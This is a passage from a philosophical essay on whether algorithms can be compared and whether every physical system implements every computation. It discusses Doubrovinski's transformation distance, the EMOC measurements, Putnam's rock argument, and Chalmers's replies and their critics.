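Suppose Alice and Bob have each written a mergesort and Carol has written a quicksort. Each program can be in or out of a class, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible classes, including the empty one. If every class counts as a property, two programs share a property whenever some class contains both.

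| Pair | Classes that contain both |
|---|---|
| Alice's and Bob's | {Alice, Bob} and {Alice, Bob, Carol} |
| Alice's and Carol's | {Alice, Carol} and {Alice, Bob, Carol} |
| Bob's and Carol's | {Bob, Carol} and {Alice, Bob, Carol} |

Three programs can form eight possible classes, counting the empty one. Every pair of programs shares exactly two of these classes and differs in exactly four, since two classes contain the first program without the second and two contain the second without the first. For any number of things, these counts are also the same for every pair. A class that contains two given things out of n can include or leave out each of the other n − 2, so any two things share 2ⁿ⁻² classes.

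Ordinary properties can quickly be combined to pick out arbitrary classes, which weakens the natural objection that an arbitrary class is not a property. Suppose that, of three programs, only Alice's and Bob's merge lists, and only Bob's and Carol's have a variable called p. Combining these two properties with "and", "or" and "not" picks out all eight classes of the three programs. The class of Alice's and Carol's programs, for example, contains every program that lacks at least one of the two properties.

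In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson examines whether a stricter view of properties would help. Refusing to count properties that nothing has removes only the empty class, so every pair still shares two properties. Counting only the most specific properties gives each distinguishable thing one property to itself, so no pair shares any. Blumson concludes that likeness does depend on shared properties, but that some must count for more because they are more natural or more important. Watanabe later connected the theorem with Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) proves a general theorem covering both cases and traces this relativity to logic and language.

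Weights break the tie. If "merges lists" has a weight of 3 and every other class a weight of 1, the two mergesorts share a total weight of 4 and every other pair shares 2. If "has a variable called p" gets the 3 instead, which is equally valid mathematically, Bob's mergesort is closer to Carol's quicksort than to Alice's mergesort.

For algorithms, names, comments and the order of independent steps would need little or no weight, while the intermediate results, the growth in time and memory, and the mathematical fact that makes the method work would need a lot. These choices are fairly easy to agree on. It is harder to decide how much speed should count relative to a shared mathematical idea, which is what people disagree about when they compare the subtraction and division versions of Euclid's algorithm. Researchers must also fix the weights before using them to settle a disputed case, because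 otherwise they can adjust the weights to reproduce the judgements they already had.

### A distance made of transformations

Doubrovinski tries to measure similarity without a list of features. His distance between two programs depends on the Kolmogorov complexity of the procedure needed to turn one into the other without changing what it computes. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed reference machine. A million zeros have a low complexity because a short program can print them. A million random coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, since they have no pattern that a shorter program could use.

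Doubrovinski calls the permitted transformations interpreters. An interpreter takes any program as input, always halts, and returns a program for the same function. For example, an interpreter might remove comments. If a short interpreter turns one very long program into another, it is too short to contain both, so it must use something about their structure.

His first idea was to call two programs essentially the same if an interpreter simpler than either of them turns one into the other. That relation is not transitive. Allowing chains of such interpreters makes it transitive but creates a problem with subroutines. Suppose two huge programs are identical except that one finds a minimum spanning tree with Kruskal's fast algorithm and the other uses a brute-force search. An interpreter that swaps the two subroutines is simple compared with the huge programs, so the programs count as the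 same even though the subroutines, their only difference, do not.

Doubrovinski therefore defines a distance between programs instead of trying to define when they are the same. Two programs for the same function are within a distance K if a chain of interpreters, each with complexity below K, leads from one to the other. The chain can be any length, because only its most complex interpreter counts.

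Small edits can lead from any program to any other, but not all of them are permitted transformations. Imagine a language in which every program contains two pieces of code, and an initial 1 or 2 selects which piece will run. Starting with Kruskal's algorithm in the first place and a 1 in front, one could type the brute-force search into the second place letter by letter, change the 1 to a 2, and then delete Kruskal's algorithm. Changing the 1 to a 2 is not permitted, because an interpreter has to preserve the function of every program it could receive, not just this one, and in most programs the two pieces of code compute different functions.

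Doubrovinski proves that, under this restriction, the distance between programs for the same function has no upper limit. Suppose there were a limit. Only finitely many interpreters have a complexity below any given limit, so applying them in every possible order, starting from one program for the function, would eventually list every program for the function and no others. Recursion theory rules out such a list, because it would also yield a list of all the programs that never halt.

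### Short programs and long chains

The distance works least well on the textbook algorithms that give people their intuitions, because it puts all short programs for the same function close together, however different their methods are. For any two programs that compute the same function, there is an interpreter that stores both, swaps them, and leaves all other programs alone. Its complexity is at most about the sum of theirs. If a mergesort and an insertion sort each fit into 1,000 bits, they are at most about 2,000 bits apart, plus a small overhead. An interpreter that removes comments could easily need a similar number of bits, because it must contain enough of the language's grammar to recognise a comment.

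Dividing the distance by the complexity of the programs would not help much, because the subroutine problem would recur. Adding the same long, random comment to the sieve of Eratosthenes and to AKS would hardly change the distance between them but would greatly increase their complexity, so the ratio would shrink almost to zero.

The rule about chains has another consequence, which is more important here. If one chain leads from A to B and another from B to C, joining them gives a chain from A to C whose most complicated step is no worse than before. Apart from a fixed constant, the distance from A to C is therefore at most the larger of the two distances, which is a stricter limit than their sum. Doubrovinski welcomes this because it groups programs into a neat hierarchy of clusters, but it also means that small steps never add up. In the quicksort series, one interpreter can recognise a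 particular program with its cut-off M and replace M with M + 1. This change preserves the function, because the program sorts correctly for every M, and the interpreter's complexity does not depend on M. A program with a cut-off of 9 is therefore about as close to one with a cut-off of a billion as to one with a cut-off of 10, even though the program with a cut-off of a billion uses only insertion sort on any list of ordinary size.

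Being within any chosen limit is therefore an equivalence relation (up to the constant), so the argument from small changes still applies to it. A distance avoids this argument only if many small steps can add up to a large distance.

### The choice of reference machine

The same string can have different complexities on different machines. The usual defence is the invariance theorem, under which a string's complexities on any two general-purpose machines differ by at most a constant that depends on the machines but not on the string. This is because each machine can simulate the other if it first receives a fixed set of instructions. The constant hardly matters for very long strings.

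The choice of machine can greatly change the Kolmogorov complexity of any particular string. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller takes a string of a million random bits, whose complexity on a sensible machine is about a million. He then defines another machine that prints that string when its input is 0. If the input starts with 1, the new machine ignores the 1 and behaves like the sensible machine. On the new machine, the string has a complexity of 1, while the complexity of every other string rises by one bit. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes the same trick for programming languages.

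A machine of this sort could assign a one-bit code to the interpreter that converts between the sieve and AKS. The two algorithms would then be closer together than the sieve and a copy of it with one comment removed. Distances would still have no upper limit, since that result holds for any machine, but the ranking of any particular pairs would depend on which machine was chosen.

Müller's second machine looks rigged, and he tried to define that impression mathematically. The rigged machine needs only one bit to imitate the sensible one, while the sensible machine needs all million bits to imitate the rigged one. Perhaps unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate. He imagined a random walk in which each machine turns into another that it can imitate, and hoped to weight machines by how often the walk visits them in the long run. But he proved that no such long-run frequencies exist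 for the set of all machines, because the walk can move away forever along a series of machines that mostly imitate slightly altered copies of themselves. Müller argues that other attempts will fail too, since shuffling the names of the output strings always gives an equally good candidate.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the choice of machine an outstanding problem and notes that it amounts to choosing how to encode programs, where intuitions about naturalness may be easier to defend. For Doubrovinski's distance, a well-known programming language would be a sensible convention, and nobody would seriously propose the rigged machine. But the distance was attractive because it seemed to avoid having to choose features, and choosing a language reintroduces that kind of choice. Some transformations that take a short program in a language with division built in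 will take a long one in a language with only subtraction.

### Measuring programs as they run

Sohail and Ali openly choose which features to compare. Their framework, EMOC, runs programs on selected inputs and describes each program by a list of numbers with four components.

| Component | What it records |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | Whether outputs disagree on any test input (1 if they do, 0 if not) |
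| Memory | How memory use grows as the input gets larger |
| Operations | How many of each basic operation, such as addition, the program uses |
| Complexity | How running time grows as the input gets larger |

Growth is the ratio of running times at consecutive input sizes, so ten sizes give nine ratios. Each time a list doubles in length, mergesort takes a little more than twice as long and insertion sort about four times as long. Using ratios removes most of the effect of a faster computer. The choice of inputs still matters, because insertion sort is very fast on a list already in order, so Sohail and Ali include worst cases where they know them.

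Stricter tests of equivalence wrongly separate a program that computes a² + b² from one that computes b² + a². EMOC matches them because they use the same operations the same number of times. EMOC has more trouble with wasted work. Sohail and Ali take a program that checks whether a² + b² = c² and add a line that computes the factorials of a and b but never uses them, which changes the operations and the running time. They would remove such code before comparing programs. That is reasonable, but it assumes without argument that wasted work doesn't change the algorithm, and Yanofsky disagrees with Bergstra and Middelburg about that.

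The two programs that return 181 are also hard to tell apart with EMOC. One searches through a hundred million pairs of numbers and the other just returns the answer, but neither uses its input. Their time and memory therefore do not grow with the input, so every ratio is about 1, and only the count of operations distinguishes them.

To test EMOC, Sohail and Ali collected 350 Python programs that sort a list, search a list or test whether a number is prime. The programmers had labelled each program with the algorithm it used, and a reviewer confirmed each label. For the sorting programs, Sohail and Ali gave a standard clustering method the EMOC numbers and the correct number of algorithms, but not the labels. Its groups matched the labels for 79.1 per cent of the programs. They report no such figure for the other two problems. They also report none for a simpler measure, such as running time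 alone, so it is hard to tell how much each component of EMOC contributes.

This is a decent result for a crude description, but Sohail and Ali required two implementations of one algorithm to always be closer than implementations of different ones. About one program in five ended up in the wrong group, so EMOC probably does not meet this condition, although the clustering method may have caused some of the errors. EMOC does ignore at least some irrelevant differences, since one of the two most similar bubble sorts in the collection has Portuguese comments and variable names.

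Sohail and Ali also used EMOC on sorting programs written by language models. When they raised the temperature of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 0.75 to 1.1, which makes its output more random, the programs used a wider range of operations. But they concluded that the higher temperature did not produce a high variety of algorithm types. Evidently, different ways of writing the same few methods can increase the spread in the EMOC numbers.

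Unless somebody rescales the measurements, their units determine how much each one counts, because the clustering method treats a difference of 2 in a time ratio like a difference of 2 in the number of additions. But that difference in the time ratio may separate mergesort from insertion sort, while two extra additions may only mean that a programmer calculated an index twice. Sohail and Ali describe their measurements as "what we believe to be all the key elements" needed to tell algorithms apart. They can check that belief for sorting algorithms, whose names programmers already agree on, but there are no such labels for checking how alike two decision procedures are.

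### What Rice's theorem rules out

By Rice's theorem, no program can classify all programs by a non-trivial property of the functions they compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

The proof for one such property, sorting lists correctly, shows how the theorem works. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program sorts correctly. Given any program P and input x, one could write a new program that runs P on x, ignores the result, and then sorts the list it was given. The new program sorts correctly if P halts on x, but never starts sorting if P runs for ever. Running the checker on the new program would therefore determine whether P halts on x, which Turing proved no program can do in every case.

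As LukasM replied, the theorem does not directly apply to finer classifications such as algorithmic similarity. But finer classifications are not always easier to compute. Doubrovinski's distance distinguishes programs that compute the same function, and he proves that, for programs whose function is defined on infinitely many inputs, one could not calculate the distance even with the answers to every halting question. Nor could one estimate it to within any computable margin of error.

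Kolmogorov complexity supports LukasM's other reply, that a classification can be enlightening without being computable. No program can calculate it for every string, yet every string has a definite complexity on a given machine, and mathematicians have used it to define randomness for single strings. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes a way to approximate a string's complexity by running all programs in parallel and keeping the shortest one found so far that produces the string. This search gives better and better upper limits, though in general nobody can tell when it has reached the true value.

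No such search converges on Doubrovinski's distance, because one would first have to know that each transformation halts on every program and never changes what a program computes. People can still prove this in particular cases, as with the interpreter that raises the cut-off in quicksort. Such a proof shows that two programs are close, but proving that they are far apart means ruling out every chain of simple transformations, including ones nobody has thought of. Other measures might be easier to work with, such as Vanessa Kosoy's suggestion of asking how easily one program's run can be decoded from another's. Goodman's objection is a greater threat to a theory of algorithmic similarity than undecidability is, because the similarity of two algorithms has no definite value until someone has fixed the respects in which to compare them and the weight of each.

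## The argument that every physical system implements every computation

Whether a brain or a waterfall runs, or implements, a program depends partly on which of its physical conditions count as which states of the program, so even a perfect method for comparing programs would not settle the question. A well-known argument aims to show that, under a natural definition of implementation, a rock implements every computation.

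The argument is usually about finite-state automata, which are machines with finitely many states and a fixed rule for moving between them. For example, a traffic light that goes from green to amber to red and back to green implements an automaton with three states.

### The simple mapping account

The simple mapping account is the most straightforward definition of implementation. As Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, spells it out, a physical system P implements a computational model M if and only if two conditions hold:

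1. There is a grouping of P's detailed physical states into types, and a function f from these types to the states of M.
2. Whenever P is in a type p₁ with f(p₁) = m₁, and M's rule takes m₁ to m₂, P goes into a type p₂ with f(p₂) = m₂.

The function f is a state mapping. Even in ordinary cases, it has to group many physical states together. Over an evening, a green light goes through many slightly different physical states as the lamp warms up and dust settles on the lens, and all of them count as green.

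The account has two attractions. Systems made of different materials, such as brass cogs and a chip, can implement the same program. Implementation also doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Sprevak (2012) points out in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* that a suitable mapping either exists or doesn't, whether or not anyone has noticed it or finds it useful. People who want to explain minds by the computations brains carry out need this objectivity, because an explanation that relied on an observer's interests would already assume a mind.

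The trouble is that the first condition puts no limit on how one may group the states.

### From a pail of water to a theorem

The philosopher Ian Hinckfuss raised the problem in 1978, in a discussion of computation at the Australasian Association of Philosophy. His example was a pail of water in the sun. So much happens among its molecules that some of this activity might briefly have the same structure as the program of a human mind.

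In 1990 John Searle similarly claimed that a wall implements WordStar, a word processor of the time. A typical wall contains more than 10²⁵ moving atoms, so Searle thought that some pattern in it was bound to match the program. Sprevak notes that a sceptic could reasonably ask Searle to show that such a pattern exists. Hilary Putnam had already described a way to construct one in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988), where he offered a proof that "every ordinary open system" implements every finite automaton. Almost every physical system is open, meaning that its surroundings can affect it.

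LukasM's post gives an informal version of the argument, using a bucket of water. LukasM imagines a diagram of all the states of some system A, with an arrow from each state to the next, and a diagram of the same kind for the bucket. The bucket has so many states that there would "almost certainly" be a way to group them that turns its diagram into A's. LukasM calls this a heuristic argument and mentions that better versions exist.

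A large number of states is not enough to guarantee the result. Suppose a system has three states and cycles forever from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. No grouping of these states makes the system alternate between A and B. If 1 counts as A, then 2 must count as B and 3 as A, so 1 must also count as B, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction arises for a cycle of any odd length, however long. Curtis-Trudel's reconstruction of the argument has a similar gap. Curtis-Trudel notes that if a system has as many types of state as a model has states, one can always define a rule on the types that copies the model's rule. But the system may not obey that rule. For example, a light switch that stays where it is put has two positions, and an automaton that alternates between A and B has two states, but the switch does not alternate.

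### Putnam's proof

Putnam avoids both problems by choosing the groups to fit what the system actually does. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:04, and an automaton that alternates between two states, so that in four steps it runs A, B, A, B. (Putnam used seven minutes, but four are enough.)

The rock's exact physical state, down to the last particle, changes all the time. Let s₁ be the set of all the exact states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₄. If the rock is never in the same exact state twice, these sets do not overlap. We then define two broader physical states. The rock is in state a when its exact state is in s₁ or s₃, and in state b when its exact state is in s₂ or s₄. We map a to A and b to B.

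| Minute | Exact states | Larger state | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00–12:01 | s₁ | a | A |
| 12:01–12:02 | s₂ | b | B |
| 12:02–12:03 | s₃ | a | A |
| 12:03–12:04 | s₄ | b | B |

During these four minutes, whenever the rock is in a state that maps to A, it next enters one that maps to B, and vice versa. The rock therefore implements the automaton according to the simple mapping account.

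The rock's states over the same four minutes can be mapped to any other automaton. For one that goes from A to B to C and then stays in C, s₁ maps to A, s₂ to B, and "s₃ or s₄" to C. In general, whoever writes the mapping first does the computation, working out which state the automaton would be in at each step, and then puts the rock's state at that step into the group for that automaton state.

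One of the proof's three premises is that the rock's exact state never repeats. Putnam's reason is that every ordinary system receives electromagnetic and gravitational signals from natural clocks. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers suspects that these signals might sometimes cancel out, but he accepts the premise because it would be bad enough if every system that never repeats implemented every automaton.

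Another premise is that any grouping of states is allowed. Physical states often group very different arrangements of particles, which counts against many people's first reaction that "s₁ or s₃" isn't a real state. Sprevak's examples are the total heat energy of a rock and the states of a computer, which can correspond to signals in different components in different places. Some critics also complain that Putnam's states change their meaning over time. Chalmers thinks this is a misreading, because a and b are fixed sets of physical states, and Putnam uses the time of day only to pick them out. Banning such groupings would require an objective standard of naturalness or simplicity, and Chalmers doubts that a suitable one exists.

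Putnam's remaining premise is that implementation depends only on what the rock actually does, not on what it would have done if, for example, a cloud had passed over it at 12:02.

If the conclusion were true, it would be hard to explain anything by the algorithm a system uses. Selection sort takes on the order of n² steps to sort n items, so one might explain a laptop's slowness by saying that it runs selection sort and not mergesort. As Curtis-Trudel points out, this explanation fails if the laptop also implements mergesort and every other sorting algorithm. It would also be impossible to predict a robot's path from the path-finding program it implements, because the robot would also implement programs that lead somewhere else. And if running the right computation is enough for having a mind, then a rock would have one, and a human brain would have every possible mind at once. A few philosophers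 accept that every system implements every computation and try to make this harmless, but most conclude that the simple mapping account is wrong.

### What the rock would have done

Chalmers attacks the premise about the actual run. He argues that a rule such as "A goes to B" means that if the system were in A, however it had got there, it would go to B. The counterfactual condition on implementation requires a mapping to hold for what the system would have done as well as for what it did. An adding machine, for example, must give the right answer to every sum people enter, and it must also be true that it would have answered other sums correctly.

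One problem with Putnam's rock is that its transitions are not reliable. A slightly warmer day could have sent it from s₁ to a state that belongs to neither group. Putnam argues that being in state a causes the rock to go into state b, because somebody who knew everything about physics could work out b from a. But that person would also have to know what the surroundings are doing to the rock during the later minute. Chalmers replies that this is hardly better than predicting the next state after learning what it is. Chrisley (1995), in *Why everything doesn't realize every computation*, also finds Putnam's notion of causation too weak. He adds that Searle, unlike Putnam, admitted that causal and counterfactual conditions could remove the threat that every system implements every computation.

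The rock also lacks any counterpart to states the automaton does not visit. Suppose the automaton has two more states, C and D, which alternate with each other but cannot be reached from A or B. Its rule covers what would happen if it started in C, but nothing in the rock corresponds to C. The rock therefore matches only a trace, the sequence of states an automaton goes through on one run. Chalmers therefore requires the mapping to cover every state of the automaton and every transition in its rule.

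Putnam had expected this kind of objection. On a standard analysis, what would have happened depends on which possible worlds are most similar to the actual one, and he thought similarity between worlds was even vaguer than implementation. Chalmers answers that his condition does not need this comparison. It requires only that the system go from A to B in all, or perhaps most, of the situations where it is in A, much as the law of gravity holds for any two masses and not just for two masses today between 12:00 and 12:07. This seems right, although "perhaps most" leaves it somewhat vague which situations can be ignored.

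### A clock and a dial

Many philosophers once thought that the counterfactual condition solved the problem. According to Sprevak, Chalmers himself first presented the condition as sufficient on its own. In 1996, however, he showed that a system needs only two modest extra parts to satisfy it for any automaton without input.

One part is a clock, meaning anything that reliably passes through a series of different states whatever happens around it. The other is a dial, which can be in any of several positions and stays in whichever one it is put. Take the automaton in which A and B alternate and C and D alternate, and map the combinations of clock and dial like this:

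| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

Suppose the dial is actually at 1, so that the system runs through A, B, A, B. If somebody had set it to 2, the system would have run through C, D, C, D, as the automaton's rule requires. The clock is reliable, so a passing cloud makes no difference. For an automaton with more states, one uses more positions of the dial. (The clock must also never run out, because otherwise the rule fails at the last tick.)

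Chalmers thinks that most physical systems contain something like a clock and a dial. Radioactive decay might provide the clock, and marks on a rock could serve as the dial. Sprevak remarks that one could also put a wristwatch inside the system. The counterfactual condition therefore barely weakens the claim of universal implementation for automata of this kind.

Chalmers attributes the problem to the argument's use of automata without input. Each state of such an automaton has exactly one successor, so the automaton follows a fixed path until it enters a cycle. There may be several separate paths, and some may join, but the automaton has no other structure. Chalmers compares it to a wind-up toy. It is a poor model of a mind, because what a person does next depends on what happens to them.

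### Adding input

An example from Alan Turing shows how much difference input makes. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) describes a wheel with three positions and a brake. At each step, the wheel moves to the next position if the brake is off and stays where it is if the brake is on, so the number of possible histories doubles each time. After 266 steps, which take less than five minutes at one step per second, there are about 10⁸⁰ possible histories, a common estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

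A clock and a dial cannot implement the wheel. Suppose that, with the dial at 1, the clock's first state stands for the wheel's first position. The clock then moves to its next state whether the brake is on or off. That next state would have to stand for the first position if the brake was on and the second if it was off, but it can't stand for both.

Adding a record of all past inputs avoids this problem. The system's state after "brake on" then differs from its state after "brake off", so the two can go into different groups. Chalmers proves that any system with such a record and a dial implements every automaton that has the same input-output behaviour as the system. For example, one machine might output 0 whatever number it receives, while another exhaustively tests whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 in either case. If we add a dial and a tape recorder to the first machine,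 we can let each possible recording stand for the state the prime tester would be in after those inputs. The first machine then counts as an implementation of the prime tester, though it never tests whether a number is prime.

This result is worse for a theory of algorithms than the one about the rock, because two machines that compute the same function in completely different ways would, with a little extra equipment, implement the same automata. The theory could then distinguish algorithms only by the functions they compute, which would reduce sameness of algorithm to extensional equivalence. Putnam had drawn the parallel conclusion about minds, that functionalism would collapse into behaviourism, on which only behaviour counts.

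Chalmers notes another way to reach the same conclusion. We can reduce any two finite automata with the same input-output behaviour to the same smallest automaton by merging states whose differences don't affect present or future output. If we ignore the output's timing, the prime tester reduces to a one-state machine that always outputs 0. So we can't dismiss the larger machine's extra states as mere detail without also dismissing the method.

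The demand for inputs can also be strict or lax. Sprevak thinks it rules out almost nothing if any physical influence may count as any input, since Putnam's trick can also be applied to a thin boundary drawn around a rock. If a word processor's inputs have to be keystrokes and its outputs have to be text, a wall is not a word processor. But this stricter demand does not limit what happens inside the machine, where the algorithm is.

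Zenil (2013), in *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test*, asks how far natural systems can be programmed instead of trying to identify their internal states. He starts a system in different conditions, records what it does each time, and uses a compression program to estimate how much its behaviour changes. A system that behaves much the same under all conditions gets a low score. This is a sensible way to separate computers from rocks, and it allows for degrees of programmability. But because the score measures only how programmable a system is, it could not distinguish a laptop running mergesort from the same laptop running quicksort.

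### One run on a known input

Some critics of the counterfactual condition defend a more modest claim than Putnam's. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a given program on a given input. Bishop reasons that although the wheel has an enormous number of possible histories, its states form a single list once it has run and the sequence of brake positions is known. One can then match that list to the states of a rock or a digital counter, as Putnam did.

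Bishop concludes from this that no functional account can explain feelings and visual experiences. If a robot had experiences because it went through certain states for ten minutes, then a counter that went through matching states would have them too. The argument also assumes that experience depends only on what actually happens. Tim Maudlin has argued for a similar premise. Suppose a machine has a connection that is unused in the present run but would matter for a different input. It is hard to believe that blocking this connection could switch off an experience, even though the machine would no longer satisfy the same counterfactuals. Chalmers accepts that the question needs separate treatment but holds that such counterfactuals are part of what it is to have a computational organisation.

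Chalmers's argument is the stronger one where algorithms are concerned. Bergstra and Middelburg's programs for evaluating a formula that is never true take the same steps as each other on every possible input, yet seem to express different algorithms. If all the runs together don't determine the algorithm, a single run can't. A film of somebody doing long division matches the trace of the method for one pair of numbers, but the film can't divide. Bishop's result therefore supports a conclusion about consciousness, if one accepts the extra premise, but not the conclusion that rocks and laptops use the same algorithms.

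### States with separate parts

Chalmers's own solution is to use a different kind of automaton, the combinatorial-state automaton, whose states consist of several parts, like the squares on a Turing machine's tape or the neurons in a brain. Its rule determines each part's next value from the current values of the parts and the inputs. To implement it, a physical system must have a separate component for each part, and the components must affect one another as the rule requires.

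For example, suppose an automaton's state has two parts, x and y, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step, x takes the old value of y, and y takes the opposite of the old value of x. Starting from (0, 0), the automaton goes to (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0) and back to (0, 0).

As an ordinary automaton, this is a cycle of four states, which the rock can easily match. Now let the left half of the rock carry x and the right half carry y. Suppose the rock is in a state that stands for (0, 0), and somebody changes only the left half, to a state that stands for 1. The rule takes (1, 0) to (0, 0), so the right half would now have to end up in a state for 0 instead of the state for 1 it would otherwise have reached. Putnam's construction gives no reason to expect this. The two halves of a rock influence each other, but not in the particular way this rule requires, and a brain-sized automaton would have billions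 of parts, each with a requirement of this sort.

The tape-recorder trick does not help much either. Suppose an automaton has three parts, and each component of the physical system records its own past. The mapping fails because the next value of a part generally depends on the other parts, which its component has not recorded. If each component instead records the full history of all three, the mapping works for every combination, but the records triple in length at every step. After 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start. Chalmers concludes that no system of a physically possible size could implement a complicated automaton in this way.

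He still finds it troubling that a system of impossible size would count as an implementation, because intuitively it lacks the right structure however large it is. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, instead of a huge list of special cases, but he doesn't work out the details.

### Does the stricter account work?

Sprevak argues that it doesn't. He first shows that the change of notation does little by itself. Any state with several parts can be written as one number. If the parts have the values 1 and 2, for example, the number could be 2¹ × 3² = 18, and factorising it recovers the parts. An ordinary automaton can therefore have exactly the same states and transitions as a combinatorial one. The difference comes from the demand that the physical components be independent, and how much that demand rules out depends on what "independent" means.

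Chalmers proposes that each component must occupy its own region of space, but this excludes some real computers. An AM radio signal can carry several pieces of information at different frequencies in the same place, and early computers stored data as pulses that travelled one after another through the same tube of mercury. Chalmers himself mentions a similar difficulty with modern computers, which move data around in memory while a program is running. But he can't drop the requirement, because without it the combinatorial account becomes equivalent to the earlier one.

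Sprevak also thinks that the demand is too permissive. By Putnam's argument, each of several neighbouring regions of a rock implements any automaton one likes. If whatever crosses the borders between regions is treated as their inputs and outputs, again under any mapping one likes, then the regions together go through the states of any combinatorial automaton.

This construction works for a single run, which is the easy part. Sprevak says it is not hard to extend the construction to what the regions would have done under other conditions, but does not show how. Chalmers's argument about size addresses this step. To respond correctly to every combination of states in the other regions, each region would have to carry traces of all of them, and the number of traces would multiply.

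A defender of Sprevak could point out that Chalmers assumes a longer record needs a larger system. A physical quantity with unlimited precision could hold a record of any length in a small space, and the parts of a rock do leave countless tiny traces on one another. But Chalmers requires transitions to be reliable, and other disturbances would obscure traces that small. The rock therefore probably doesn't meet this requirement, although nobody has specified how reliable the transitions must be, and Sprevak expects the answer to vary with the context.

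Sprevak's other main objection, which matters more for algorithms, concerns Chalmers's view that one can redescribe any kind of machine as a combinatorial-state automaton and then apply his definition. The redescription preserves what the machine computes, but it can lose how the machine does it. A Turing machine with its head on square 1 must pass over every square in between to read square 15,000, while any part of a combinatorial state can affect any other part in one step. A Turing machine also keeps the data on its tape separate from the mechanism that controls its head, but in the redescription both become entries in one long list. One could add labels to mark such differences, but quantum computers, chemical computers and many models in cognitive science would each need different labels. In Pylyshyn's terms, the translation gives weak equivalence, and a theory of algorithms needs strong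 equivalence. Blass and colleagues met a form of this problem when two versions of Euclid's algorithm could no longer be told apart once they were expressed as Turing machines.

Newer work has not settled the question. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) examines whether the requirement for separate parts stops triviality arguments or only means that they must be stronger. One of the results it discusses is a recent theorem about neural networks.

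### Several computations at once

Even if the stricter account keeps rocks from implementing everything, it still lets one system implement several different automata. Oron Shagrir has argued that this weaker result is also a problem for the view that computation is enough for a mind. One example of such a system is a simple electronic device with two inputs and one output, each at a low, medium or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

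| Inputs | Output | Only high counts as 1 | Medium and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low and high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| both medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| both high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

If only a high voltage counts as 1, the output is 1 exactly when both inputs are 1, so the device computes "and". If a medium voltage also counts as 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the same device computes "or". Both mappings are simple and use the same physical components. Both also hold for every possible input, so the counterfactual condition doesn't rule out either one.

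Chalmers is not worried by results of this kind. Every system implements an automaton with one state, and an ordinary computer runs many programs at the same time. An observer may choose which description to use, but each is objectively true or false. If one system implemented two automata that were each enough for a mind, he would expect two minds, each belonging to the system together with one of the automata.

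This reply is consistent, but accepting it means giving up the idea that each system uses a single algorithm. To find out whether a brain and a computer model work in the same way, we would have to ask whether they implement any of the same automata. The answer is always yes, because both implement the coarsest automaton, which has only one state. A theory would therefore still have to specify which shared automata matter.

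In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir treats implementation as only one element of computing. He argues that a system computes partly because it has semantic properties, which means roughly that its states are about something. On his view, laptops and nervous systems have such properties, while rocks, stomachs and hurricanes do not. This kind of view might also explain why the device computes "and" in one circuit and "or" in another. Sprevak also appeals to representation, to explain what makes components independent. Both proposals need an account of representation that does not depend on observers, which has proved at least as hard to find as an account of implementation.

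### How much the counterfactual condition excludes

A counting argument also supports the counterfactual condition. Suppose a system has ten states and no input. A rule gives each state one successor, so there are 10¹⁰, or ten billion, possible rules. The system follows one of them, and relabelling its states in every possible way gives at most 10! = 3,628,800 rules, less than 0.04 per cent of the total. For a system with 100 states, the proportion is below one in 10⁴². On this reasoning, a system implements only a tiny share of the automata it could have implemented with a different causal structure.

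The numbers are correct but less reassuring than they look. They concern automata with as many states as the system has. A rock has vastly more states than any automaton people care about, and Chalmers's result about the clock and the dial shows that a system with spare states can implement every small automaton without input. Almost all the automata that the count excludes are gigantic, so a system could implement a tiny fraction of all automata and still implement every one that anybody has written down. To be useful, the count would have to cover automata with inputs and separate parts, and for those, Chalmers's conditions are what limit the computations a system implements. The count would also not satisfy someone who thinks a real theory should leave each system with one computation, or very few.

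Putnam's proof refutes the simple mapping account for anyone who wants to explain a system's behaviour by the computation it carries out, but it relies on a loophole in one definition, so it does not show that no better definition exists. Giunti (2017), in *What is a physical realization*, largely agrees, calling Putnam's and Searle's arguments clearly flawed but crediting them with showing that the notion of physical realization needs a precise account. Curtis-Trudel lists proposals that add causal conditions (such as those of Chalmers, Chrisley and Matthias Scheutz), mechanistic, representational or pragmatic ones, among others, and finds no clear winner. Sprevak explains that the choice is hard because a good account should be clear, should not imply that rocks run word processors, and should not depend on anyone's beliefs or interests. He thinks it is relatively easy to meet any two of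 these demands, but that nobody has yet met all three.

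## Requiring the mapping to be natural or simple

Putnam's rock and Chalmers's tape recorder count as implementing a computation only because someone has fitted the mapping to that computation. Chalmers responded by placing stricter requirements on the physical system, but others place them on the mapping. If a mapping must already contain the whole computation for anyone to find it in a rock, the rock contributes nothing and the mapping should not count.

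This diagnosis is plausible but difficult to turn into a rule. Even ordinary mappings do some of the computation by grouping states, so a rule has to separate mappings that do a little of it from mappings that do all of it.

### Newman's objection and natural properties

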